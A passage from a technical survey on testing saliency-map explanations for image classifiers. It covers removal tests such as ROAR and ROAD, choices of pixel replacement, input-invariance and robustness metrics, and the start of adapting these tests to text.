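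Removing features one at a time assigns no importance to features that duplicate each other, such as two factors that could each trigger the same loan penalty. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also point out that testers of a convolutional network have to replace pixels with black or averaged ones instead of removing them. Their own models multiply each feature by a coefficient and combine the products, so they can switch a feature off by setting its coefficient to zero. This removes the feature more cleanly, but it works only for models built this way.

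Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, has this formula:

infidelity = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here x is the image, Φ is the map, and I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the image. I · Φ is the drop in the model's output that the map predicts, f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop, and E is the average over many random changes. If the map predicts a drop of 0.3 and the output falls by 0.5, the squared error for that change is 0.04.

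Choosing the perturbation I also means choosing what replaces the removed features. Setting I = x − x₀ replaces the whole image with a baseline x₀, and if that is the only change tested, any map with the right total gets a perfect score, just as it does on completeness. Yeh and colleagues therefore also allow swapping only some of the features for the baseline, adding noise to the baseline, or drawing from several baselines. For images, they recommend removing squares of a fixed size at random positions. They argue that removing scattered pixels means little, because the pixels around each one still carry nearly the same information.

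### Out-of-distribution inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a model's accuracy can fall simply because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour, a ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still held most of the information needed to name the object, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy occurred because it had not been trained on such images.

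Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scored pixels with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A better map makes the accuracy fall further. They tested 18 methods on three data sets, replacing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each altered data set.

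Three familiar methods did worse than a random choice of pixels: the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals during backpropagation). SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared maps, while VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared maps.

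Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked those four last, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the uninformative features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

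The main objection to ROAR, as to any retraining test, is that the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues accept this but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) raises the same objection. Because of this mismatch, ROAR is a poor choice for finding out why a particular deployed model made a mistake.

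The curve for random order can reveal the problem with less computation. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) tested a VGG-16 network on ImageNet and found that, at the start of the curve, masking random pixels lowered the class score faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This is not good evidence that a random ranking explains the network better. The curve for least-relevant-first order (LeRF) can also reveal the problem. If the output falls steeply while the tester is removing supposedly irrelevant background, the replacement itself is probably causing the drop.

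### Information leakage

The opposite error occurs when the output stays high because the altered image still reveals the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, and the tester blanks it out. A network retrained on the blanked images can then infer the class from the position of the blank, so its accuracy stays high and the test wrongly gives the map a low score.

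They describe the effect with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A reveals about B. Let C be the class, M the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class from the altered image, which determines the test result. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The last is the class information the mask would add for someone who already had the altered image. If the removed pixels are easy to spot, anyone with the image can reconstruct the mask, so the last term is zero and the result includes all the class information in the mask.

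Rong and colleagues showed that both conditions hold in practice. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, they trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from one saliency method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network trained on full images. They also trained a small network to identify the pixels that had been replaced by the average colour, and it made almost no mistakes. Anyone who tests a saliency method by retraining can run the same two checks.

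A network that has not been retrained has had no chance to learn what masks look like, but the shape of a region can still mislead it. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if insertion starts from a plain canvas and the first restored region is oval, the classifier may predict a balloon. The replacement can also leave some of the original content visible, as a light blur does. To detect this, the tester can replace the whole image and check that the probability of the class falls close to zero.

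### What each replacement assumes

Replacing a feature with black pixels assumes that dark areas contain no features. This is false for the X-ray with the black fracture and for any photograph whose subject is dark. Setting pixels to zero is also ambiguous. Many networks subtract the average colour from an image before processing it, so zero means the average colour if it is written after this step and black if it is written before. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, note that RISE sets pixels to zero after the subtraction. They add that even an input made only of zeros can activate a network, because its layers add constant terms.

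Testers who replace pixels with the average colour assume that a typical pixel is neutral. They use either a single colour for the whole data set, as Hooker and colleagues did, or a separate average for each pixel position. The position averages are brighter at the top, since many photographs have sky there. A patch of average colour is easy to spot, which makes leakage possible. It can also be too weak a perturbation. When Samek and colleagues filled small squares with position averages, the class score fell only gradually, even as they replaced more and more of the relevant squares.

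Blurring assumes that the important information is in the fine detail. It keeps the picture's colours and avoids sharp edges, which is why Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image. They reject blurring for deletion because a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred region from what surrounds it. The strength of the blur also matters. Samek and colleagues blurred with a standard deviation of 3 pixels and found that the network could still classify the image. Brunke and colleagues warn that a standard deviation of 3, or the 5 used for RISE, can leave the class probability well above zero, so they used 10.

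The choice of replacement can decide which saliency method wins, even among replacements that count as neutral by the usual standard, which is that the class probability is near zero when they cover the whole image. Brunke and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, removing one pixel at a time in MoRF order and changing only the replacement. On a photograph of a flamingo, one method won with the average colour and the other with a strong blur, although both replacements met this standard. The comparison rests on example images, and the team did not count how often the winner changes over a whole data set. They also found that RISE's own maps depend on the replacement used to make them. For one bird, RISE highlighted the left wing with one replacement and the feet with another.

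Random noise fits a different definition of relevance. Samek and colleagues call a region highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the class score, and random colours are about as arbitrary as a replacement can be. They compared four replacements by measuring the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves. The gap should be wide for a good replacement, which lowers the class score sharply when it covers relevant regions and preserves it when it covers irrelevant ones. Plain random colours and random colours matched to the statistics of photographs both gave a much wider gap than averages or blur. But the gap also depends on the quality of the map, and this comparison used maps from only one method. Noise can also resemble a feature the network recognises. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) found that adding Gaussian noise to radar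 images of floods made a network predict water wherever the noise appeared.

A patch from another image has natural colours and textures, so on its own it looks less strange than noise, but it brings its own content. A patch that replaces a dog's face may contain another dog's face, or a cat, and its edges will rarely match the surroundings. Testers deal with this by drawing many patches and averaging the results. The average reflects whatever is most common in the data, which may not be what the tester means by removing a feature.

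Interpolation fills each missing pixel from its neighbours. Rong and colleagues use a weighted average of the eight surrounding pixels, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, their values depend on each other, so they solve the equations together. They then add a little random noise to hide the regularity of the filled-in values. The small network that had spotted average-colour pixels almost perfectly made far more mistakes on interpolated ones.

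Rong and colleagues compared eight saliency methods, replacing the removed pixels either with this interpolation or with the average colour. With the average colour, the MoRF and LeRF rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. With interpolation, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.58. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, as their correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.84 in MoRF order and from 0.09 to 0.94 in LeRF order. They concluded that retraining was unnecessary and named the version without it ROAD, for remove and debias. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and about 3,900 seconds with ROAR.

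The rank of SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps from noisy copies of an image, depended on how removed pixels were filled. Hooker and colleagues had found it worse than random order. Rong and colleagues compared four versions of integrated gradients. When they filled removed pixels with the average colour, the SmoothGrad version came last if the most relevant pixels were removed first (MoRF) and first if the least relevant were removed first (LeRF). When they used interpolation instead, it came first in both orders. Such agreement shows that the test has become more consistent, but not that it is right, since the two orders can share a bias. Interpolation also assumes that a pixel resembles its neighbours. On CIFAR-10 the correlation between direct neighbours is 0.89, so interpolating a few scattered pixels restores most of what was removed, while a large hole becomes a smooth blur.

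A diffusion model, which generates images by turning noise into a picture step by step, can inpaint the hole with content that fits the rest of the scene. The result may look like an ordinary photograph, which makes it less strange as an input. But the model fills the hole with likely content, and if a dog's body is still visible, that is a dog's head. The classifier stays confident, and the test wrongly counts the head as unimportant. The filling also varies with the random seed and the generator's training data, and it takes far more computation than a constant colour. Rong and colleagues preferred interpolation to an older kind of generator, the generative adversarial network, because interpolation needs no extra training and runs fast.

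### Training the model to expect gaps

Another approach is to train the model on images with a patch deleted, as *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), by Hesse and colleagues, does, so that the altered images used in testing resemble the training data. The tester then deletes single patches and compares the saliency scores with the changes in output. Removing one patch at a time also keeps every altered image close to the original. If training picks the patch at random, its position carries no information about the class, which prevents the leakage that Rong and colleagues found.

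In this protocol's ranking of 23 methods, integrated gradients could beat both the Grad-CAM family and methods that perturb the input, although it had done worse than a random ordering on ROAR six years earlier. Models designed to be explainable did far better than standard ones, and the sign of the scores mattered more than researchers had assumed. Comparing models with the protocol also showed a trade-off between a model's accuracy and the quality of its maps.

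Training a deployed model further on damaged images produces a somewhat different model, as ROAR does, although the change is likely to be smaller than with a network trained from scratch. Single deletions also don't reveal joint effects like the one in the four-feature model.

### Patch size and shape

The size and shape of the removed regions can matter as much as what goes into them. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking pixels independently, because slight scattered changes can greatly affect a model's confidence. Wang and Wang saw the same effect when they compared six methods. The three that mark isolated pixels (gradient maps, deconvolution and guided backpropagation) beat the three that mark connected areas.

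To separate the effect of scattering from the effect of the pixels' content, Wang and Wang took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of about 50,000, and masked them in random order. This lowered the class score faster than masking in Grad-CAM's own order or in a fully random order. The advantage was greatest when about half of the chosen pixels were masked, and it disappeared when all of them were, because the masked area was then the same as Grad-CAM's. Both the content of the pixels and their scattering had contributed to the drop in the score.

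In tests with retraining, the bias runs the other way. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps with operations that use neither the model nor the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They traced the improvement to blurry masks and found the same link on three data sets and with ROAD. A likely reason is that a blurry mask removes whole neighbourhoods. Retrained networks and interpolation can both recover isolated missing pixels from those around them, but neither can recover much of a large gap.

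A tester can reduce both biases by dividing the image into fixed patches, adding up each map's scores within each patch, and removing whole patches. The removed regions then have the same shape for every method, but a map can no longer do better on the test by showing detail finer than a patch.

Schlegel and Hänsch studied patches and replacements together in July 2026. Their network marks water in satellite radar images and was trained and tested on about 450 images of 512 by 512 pixels from eleven floods. To make saliency maps, they replaced one region at a time and measured how the probability of water changed in the rest of the area the network had marked as water. The regions were either squares of 8, 32 or 128 pixels a side, or superpixels, which are irregular regions that follow the edges in an image.

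Larger squares got larger scores because they changed more of the image, so scores from different patch sizes are not comparable. A large square that covers a narrow river and its banks gives them a single score, so you can't tell which part mattered. Superpixels kept the river separate when their size suited it. Small squares give more detail but take longer, because without overlap an image of this size needs 16 runs of the model for the largest squares and 4,096 for the smallest.

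The choice of replacement had an even stronger effect, because in radar every value has a physical meaning. Water reflects little of the signal back to the satellite and looks dark, so the lowest value in an image resembles water. Putting that value on land created a false patch of water, and land came out as important in every kind of scene. When Schlegel and Hänsch used the average value of land instead, the maps changed from scene to scene. Water counted as evidence against water in scenes with the most water, but as evidence for it in scenes with somewhat less. They also tried single values drawn from the surroundings and patches from other images. Averaged over many draws, both gave maps similar to those from the land average, because most pixels in the data are land. Shuffling the pixels within each patch kept their values but destroyed their arrangement, and the maps then highlighted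 the shoreline.

They checked these maps with a deletion test. After noise had failed, they replaced water with the average land value of the same image, and land with its average water value. On 44 test images, they tracked the overlap between predicted and true water, measured from 0 to 1. For maps made with the lowest value as the replacement, overlap stayed near 0.8 as the top-ranked regions were removed, which suggests that the network did not rely on those regions. For maps made with the land average, overlap fell to about 0.3 within the first 10% of removals in the scenes with the least water. It fell much later in scenes where the same replacement ranked land above water.

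No replacement gave the most faithful maps everywhere, although maps that ranked water above land agreed better with the test. However, the test probably favours such maps, because it turns water into land and then measures how well the network finds water. Schlegel and Hänsch raise a related doubt about shuffling, which scored well in scenes with small pools and streams. Shuffling mixes water and land within a patch, so the map may have marked these places because the shoreline was broken up, and then scored well because they contained water. The study covers one network and one kind of image, but it shows that a replacement that is harmless in one field can have a specific meaning in another.

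### Matching the replacement to the claim

Wang and Wang observe that there is no theoretical justification for treating any replacement as truly uninformative. A tester can still choose one that fits the claim being tested by stating what the altered image is meant to represent.

| Claim | Replacement | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| This existing model would lose its prediction without the content of these regions | Interpolation for small regions, inpainting for large ones | That the filling does not bring the object back, and that random order does clearly worse |
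| The regions matter in comparison with a stated alternative, such as dry land | Values or patches that show the alternative | That the model treats the replacement as the alternative |
| The marked regions are enough for the prediction | Insertion on a strongly blurred copy | That the blurred copy alone gives the class a probability near zero |
| The method finds the informative pixels in a data set | Average colour or interpolation, with retraining | How accurate a network trained on the masks alone is |
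| The method scores patches correctly for a model that the tester can still train | Single deletions, after training with deleted patches | That the training has not changed the model's accuracy much |
| The model depends on how the pixels are arranged | Shuffling within each patch | That the patches are small enough not to mix different objects |

The tester should then repeat the test with a second replacement that represents the same thing, keeping the patches the same for every method. Including at least one replacement that the methods did not use to make their maps is safer, although Brunke and colleagues found an example where RISE did better with a blur than with the average colour it had used. If the order of the methods changes between the two replacements, the test does not support a ranking.

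To test the claim that the fracture detector relies on a dark line in the bone, a tester can replace the line with a patch of intact bone from another patient, matched for position and brightness. The result approximates an X-ray of the same bone without the break, which is a natural comparison. The tester should first put such patches into X-rays without fractures and confirm that the detector's output hardly changes.

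## Making changes that should not matter

A tester can also change an input without changing the model's output, then check whether the saliency map stays the same. This test removes nothing, so the tester doesn't have to choose a replacement value. The hard part is making sure that the change doesn't affect the output. Testers either alter the model so that it cancels the change exactly, or keep the change so small that the output should barely change.

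### A shift that the model cancels

Kindermans and colleagues altered the model in their test of input invariance. Let x be an image and m a shift, which is the same for every image. A neuron in the first layer has weights w and a constant term b, called its bias, and it computes w·x + b. After the shift, the neuron receives x + m instead, and Kindermans and colleagues change its bias to b − w·m. It then computes

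w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

If a network's first layer is altered to cancel a shift in the image, the layer's output stays the same, and so does the output of every later layer. A saliency method passes if it gives the same map for the original network and image as for the altered network and shifted image.

They trained a network to 98.3% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In the first test they subtracted 1 from every pixel, and in a second they added a checkerboard pattern.

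| Method | Same shift for every pixel | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Pass (follows from the equation) |
| Gradient times input | Fail | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Fail | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Pass | Fail |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Fail | Fail |
| PatternAttribution | Pass | Pass |

The two networks have the same gradient because they have the same weights and the same active neurons. Gradient times input multiplies this gradient by the input, so the shift changes the scores, as in the two-feature model.

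For integrated gradients, the result depends on the baseline, or reference point. Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest value in the data, which moves from 0 to −1 along with the images, so the difference between image and baseline stays the same. A baseline of zero fails because it stays fixed, representing black before the shift and white after it. The black baseline also fails on the checkerboard, because a single value for all pixels cannot follow a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. PatternAttribution, which divides the output among the inputs layer by layer, bases its reference on how the inputs vary with each neuron's output. Adding a constant does not affect this, so the method passes both tests.

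An attacker could exploit the failures. To make gradient times input produce a chosen map s, the attacker solves gradient × (x + m) = s for the shift m, which gives m = s/gradient − x. If a pixel has the value 0.5 and the gradient 2, and the attacker wants a score of 1.4, the shift is 1.4/2 − 0.5 = 0.2. Kindermans and colleagues used a drawing of a cat as the chosen map, limiting the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit in the image stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the maps from gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline. They note that a person would notice a cat in the map of a digit, but might not notice similar tampering in a language or audio model.

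A failure is less serious if the user can move the reference. If the user also adds m to the baseline x′ of integrated gradients, the difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) is still x − x′, so the method passes for any shift. Normalising the data to undo the shift has the same effect. The test therefore applies to a method together with a rule for choosing its reference, and a published result for integrated gradients means little unless the paper gives the baseline. The problem is common because shifting pixel values is a common step in preparing images for a network.

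Boggust and colleagues cite input invariance as their example of a test with noisy perturbations, but it uses no noise. It applies the same shift to every image and also changes the model, and the shift can be as large as the whole range of brightness. A method can handle such a shift well and random noise badly. The gradient passes input invariance exactly, yet when Yeh and colleagues measured how much seven kinds of map changed under small changes to MNIST images, the gradient changed the most, with a score of 0.86. SmoothGrad reduced this to 0.23, but it doesn't help with input invariance. Kindermans and colleagues found that it passes or fails according to the method whose maps it averages.

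### Small changes and the worst case

The tests with small changes leave the model as it is. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure how much the map changes for each unit of change in the input, and take the largest value they can find near the input:

robustness(x) = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Φ(x) is the saliency map for x, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a list of numbers. If the input changes by 0.1 and the map by 0.5, the ratio is 5. A low ratio is good, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value is ideal in itself and use the ratios only to compare methods.

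*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, by the same two researchers, calls almost the same quantity stability. The formula differs only for their own networks, which explain a prediction by a few learned concepts such as "diagonal stroke". For these networks, it divides by the change in the concepts instead of the change in the pixels.

Yeh and colleagues leave out the division. Their maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map within a radius r:

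maximum sensitivity(x) = max ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

The reason is easiest to see with the function f(x) = max(0, x), which many image networks apply in each layer. Its gradient is 0 below zero and 1 above it. The inputs −0.001 and 0.001 are 0.002 apart and their gradients differ by 1, so the robustness ratio is 500. For inputs ten times closer together it is 5,000, and it grows without limit as the two inputs approach zero from opposite sides. Maximum sensitivity is 1 in both cases. It stays finite as long as a method's scores are bounded, and Yeh and colleagues estimate it by trying random points.

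With continuous data, the tester can make up nearby inputs. This makes little sense for categories, such as the type of offence in COMPAS, a data set about defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each person only with real people in the test set who lie within the radius. This takes little computation, but the result depends on which people are in the test set.

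Most methods were clearly unstable in the experiments. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, a ResNet gave that class a probability of 0.7308. After a change too slight for most people to see, the probability was 0.7307, but the gradient map looked completely different. LIME and SHAP again did worse than the gradient methods. Their scores were stable for a linear classifier with two features but unstable for a small neural network on the same task, so the instability comes partly from the model.

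### Choices that the formulas leave open

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a perturbation radius of 0.1, and *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces a variant of integrated gradients, used 0.02. Whether such a radius is small depends on the model. In *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), Kiourti, Singh and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%.

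The shape of the neighbourhood also matters. The robustness formula uses a ball, but in their experiments Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let each feature change separately by up to 0.1, because this is easier to search. In a 28 by 28 pixel MNIST image, such a change can have a length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, which is 28 times the stated radius.

The pixel-by-pixel distance between two saliency maps is the same whether a thin line moves sideways by one pixel or to the other side of the image, although a person would call the maps nearly identical in the first case. Some testers therefore compare the order of the scores, or the overlap between the highest-scored features. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses structural similarity, which compares patterns within small windows, and reports a separate score that relates the change in the map to the change in the output.

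A search for the worst case finds a larger change in the saliency map than a few random tries do. *FRInGe* draws 10 random changes per image and describes the result as only an approximation of the worst case. Ten random changes cover almost none of the possible small changes to a large photograph. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, instead measure the average change Δ under ordinary disturbances, such as slight sensor noise, and report 1/(1 + Δ), so that 1 means a perfectly steady map. The average suits a user who wants to know what to expect from day to day, while someone worried about an attacker needs the worst case.

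**Normalisation.** Multiplying every score in a map by ten doesn't change the ranking but makes maximum sensitivity ten times worse. It also lowers Sengupta and colleagues' index from 0.91 to 0.5 if Δ was 0.1 and they measure plain distance. *FRInGe* avoids this by scaling every map to length 1 before comparing, but this also hides any real change in the overall size of the scores.

*FRInGe* also divides by the length of the change to the input, so its "Max Sensitivity" is closer to the robustness ratio than to the quantity Yeh and colleagues defined. This makes the score depend on image size. Random changes of up to 0.02 per value have a typical length of about 0.3 in an MNIST image and about 4.5 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The same change in the map therefore scores about 14 times better on the larger image, so scores from the two kinds of image are not comparable.

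LIME and SHAP use random samples, so their maps can change even when the input does not. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran several methods 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular data sets. They counted how many of the top features had score ranges that overlapped little enough for the features to be ranked reliably. In two data sets, SHAP gave practically the same scores in every run and always ranked more features reliably than LIME. The gap was smaller in the heart disease data, where LIME did at least as well as SHAP on 36% of the inputs. A tester who does not measure this variation between runs will wrongly attribute it to the perturbation.

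"Stability" can also refer to a test of the model's output. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is stable if the model's prediction stays the same when the tester adds a few more features to the features the explanation marked.

### When the map ought to change

All these scores treat a change in the map as a fault, even when the model reaches the same output in a different way, as 3a + 2b did earlier. This can happen after a tiny change to the input. Suppose a model returns the larger of two features, f = max(a, b). At a = 1.00 and b = 0.99, the output is 1.00 and comes entirely from a. Moving the input by only 0.014, to a = 0.99 and b = 1.00, leaves the output at 1.00, but it now comes entirely from b.

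| Map | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) | Distance between the maps | Distance divided by the change in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 100 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.08 | 5.6 |
| The same map for every input | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is exactly right at both points but gets the worst score, while the constant map gets a perfect score, as it would for any model. Yeh and colleagues raised this objection about maximum sensitivity. It applies equally to robustness, stability and input invariance, since each only compares maps with one another.

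Methods that nearly ignore their input can score well on reliability. Sengupta and colleagues included mutual information and a related statistic in their comparison, though they state that these do not explain individual predictions and serve only as reference points. Both statistics relate a feature to the model's output across a whole data set, so changing a single input hardly affects them. They scored consistently higher on reliability than the gradient methods and the methods based on Shapley values.

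A map can also change a lot under small changes to the input and still predict the model's response well. In Yeh and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet photographs, the map designed to minimise infidelity had by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but the worst maximum sensitivity, 1.33. Its low infidelity is expected given its design, but anyone who chose a method by maximum sensitivity alone would have rejected the map that best predicted the model's response.

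The tests are still useful. Yeh and colleagues also prove that if a saliency map changes much more sharply around an input than the model's output does, the map's infidelity must be high for some nearby input. Instability therefore counts against a method only when it exceeds the model's.

How much of the model's instability a map should show depends on the user. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that relies partly on the object in a picture and partly on background noise that matters only in some images. Someone debugging the classifier needs a map that includes the noise, while someone using it to learn about the objects wants the parts that matter consistently. In the table above, the gradient suits the first purpose and SmoothGrad suits the second, since SmoothGrad shows that either feature could decide the output for inputs of this kind.

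Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, tried to build the model's behaviour into the score. They give an example in which a small network assigned the same class to an input and to all its slightly altered copies, although for some copies the activity in its hidden layer resembled that of the other class. They therefore divide the change in the map by the change in the model:

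relative representation stability = max ‖(Φ(x) − Φ(x′)) / Φ(x)‖ / ‖(L(x) − L(x′)) / L(x)‖

L(x) is the activity in a chosen hidden layer, and both changes are measured as proportions of the original values. A map that changes a lot gets only a moderate score if the hidden layer also changed a lot. A second version, for models whose hidden layers can't be inspected, divides by the change in the logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. A third divides by the change in the input.

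Agarwal and colleagues compared six methods and a random control on three tabular data sets, using 100 inputs from each and 50 altered copies of each input. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the versions that use the hidden layer or the logits, on average 12.7% better than the others. The division addresses the fault in the simpler formulas, but a constant map still scores zero. The formula also fails on sparse maps such as the gradient map (1, 0), because it divides the change in the second score by zero. The tester has to add a rule for such cases, and that rule can affect the ranking.

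### Counting inputs as similar by their output

*Rethinking Robustness*, from December 2025, changes the definition of a similar input. Kiourti and colleagues argue that an image can look almost the same to a person and still be quite different to the model, especially if the model is poorly trained. A test that relies on closeness in pixels then measures the weakness of the model and blames the saliency method. In their definition, x′ is similar to x if

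|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

where F is the logit of the predicted class. Their score, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the map for x and the maps for similar inputs, and lower is better.

To find similar inputs, they train a generative adversarial network for every image they test. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from about 1,500 copies of the original. Extra loss terms keep the predicted class the same and control the logit. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

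They tested OSR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained one network properly and stopped another after one or two passes through the training data. The properly trained and stopped networks had accuracies of 99.1% and 69.0% on MNIST, 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on the X-rays. They then ranked the saliency methods on both networks, using OSR and an older sensitivity score that compares maps for nearby images of the same class.

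The older score ranked the saliency methods differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients came last for the good network and fourth for the poor one. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation went from third to last. But OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every data set. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that OSR measures the saliency method and not the quality of the model.

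The idea is sound, and checking the output is clearly better than assuming it stayed the same. The evidence for this particular score is weaker. In the examples Kiourti and colleagues show, δ is 5.0, which is very loose. If one logit falls by 5 and the others don't change, a probability of 0.99 drops to 0.40. In practice, the check is mostly a requirement that the predicted class stay the same, as in the rule from *COSE*. The extra training term, as printed, shrinks as the logit drops and is zero once the drop reaches δ, so it pushes the generator away from the original output. In practice they also drop the limit ρ on the distance between images and rely on the copies of the original to keep the generated images close. Some of these images may differ enough for an accurate map to differ too.

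The ranking could also be identical on the two networks because the formula for OSR does not normalise the maps, so a method that always produces small numbers would rank well on any network. A constant map again gets a perfect score. The results may reflect the same problem, since SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, which is measured with a removal test that correlates summed scores with drops in the output. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were among the least robust methods but had higher fidelity. The experiments cover only images. OSR would also count the two inputs to max(a, b) as similar because their outputs are equal.

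### Checks to run before trusting a score

The first check is to compute the map twice for the same unperturbed input, with different random seeds, and measure the distance between the two maps. If two runs on the original image differ by 0.30 and the map for the altered image differs from the original map by 0.35, altering the image added little to the distance. Fixing the seed removes this variation from the test, but the paper should then report it separately, because users will still encounter it.

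Next, the tester sets a limit on how far the model's logit or probability may move and checks every altered input against it. Inputs that exceed the limit should not count against the method, but the tester should report their share, since a high share means that the radius is too large for this model. The same check applies to real neighbours in a data set. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* shows two people in COMPAS whose records differ only in race, and presents the agreement between its maps for them as an advantage. It is an advantage only if the model gives both people similar outputs, because otherwise race mattered and the maps should differ.

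If the tester can access the model's hidden layers, they should also compare the activations before and after the change. For example, a network can compute max(a, b) as b + max(0, a − b). Between the two inputs in the table, the output stays at 1.00, but the neuron for a − b switches off, which explains the change in the gradient. This check is simple for input invariance, because the first layer should give identical activations up to rounding. If the tester can only query the model, nothing can replace the check, and a change in the saliency map remains ambiguous.

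Finally, the tester needs to run a second test, one that a constant map fails, on the same images and methods. Infidelity is one such test, because a fixed set of scores cannot predict drops in output that vary from image to image. The tester can also use a removal test. A map with the same score everywhere gives no order of removal and so does no better than chance, but a fixed map that marks the centre of every picture may do much better, since photographers tend to put their subject there. To detect this, the tester can give each image another image's map and run the removal test again. If the result hardly changes, the maps contain little information about the individual images, however stable they are.

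## Moving a test from images to text

Researchers designed most of the tests described so far for photographs, and several steps in these tests have no obvious equivalent for text. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels. Each can take almost any brightness and usually resembles its neighbours, so removing one deprives a network of very little information. A short sentence may have only five words, all from a fixed vocabulary. A word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can, and a single "not" can reverse the sentence's meaning.

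Image and text classifiers also often differ in their number of classes. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, so a blank image should leave very little probability for the original class. A classifier that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable has only two, and one of them gets at least half the probability even for an empty review. The probability of the original class therefore shouldn't be expected to fall near zero when all the words are removed. The tester should record the output for an empty review and compare the removal curve with that value.

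The sentence "The plot is never uninteresting", from a favourable review, can illustrate the choices that follow. Suppose a classifier responds to it and to three shortened versions like this (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Probability of "favourable" |
|---|---|
| The plot is never uninteresting | 0.90 |
| The plot is uninteresting | 0.05 |
| The plot is never | 0.45 |
| The plot is | 0.50 |

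### Subwords, words and phrases

Language models process tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A model might split "uninteresting" into "un" and "interesting". If a tester removes the token "un" from "The plot is never uninteresting", the result is "The plot is never interesting", which is a complaint. Removing whole words cannot produce that sentence.

Readers usually want one score per word, so the tester also has to combine the scores of a word's pieces. Suppose "un" scores −0.5, "interesting" 0.3 and "plot" 0.3. Adding the scores gives "uninteresting" −0.2, which ranks below "plot" by absolute value, while keeping only the score with the largest absolute value gives −0.5, which ranks above it.

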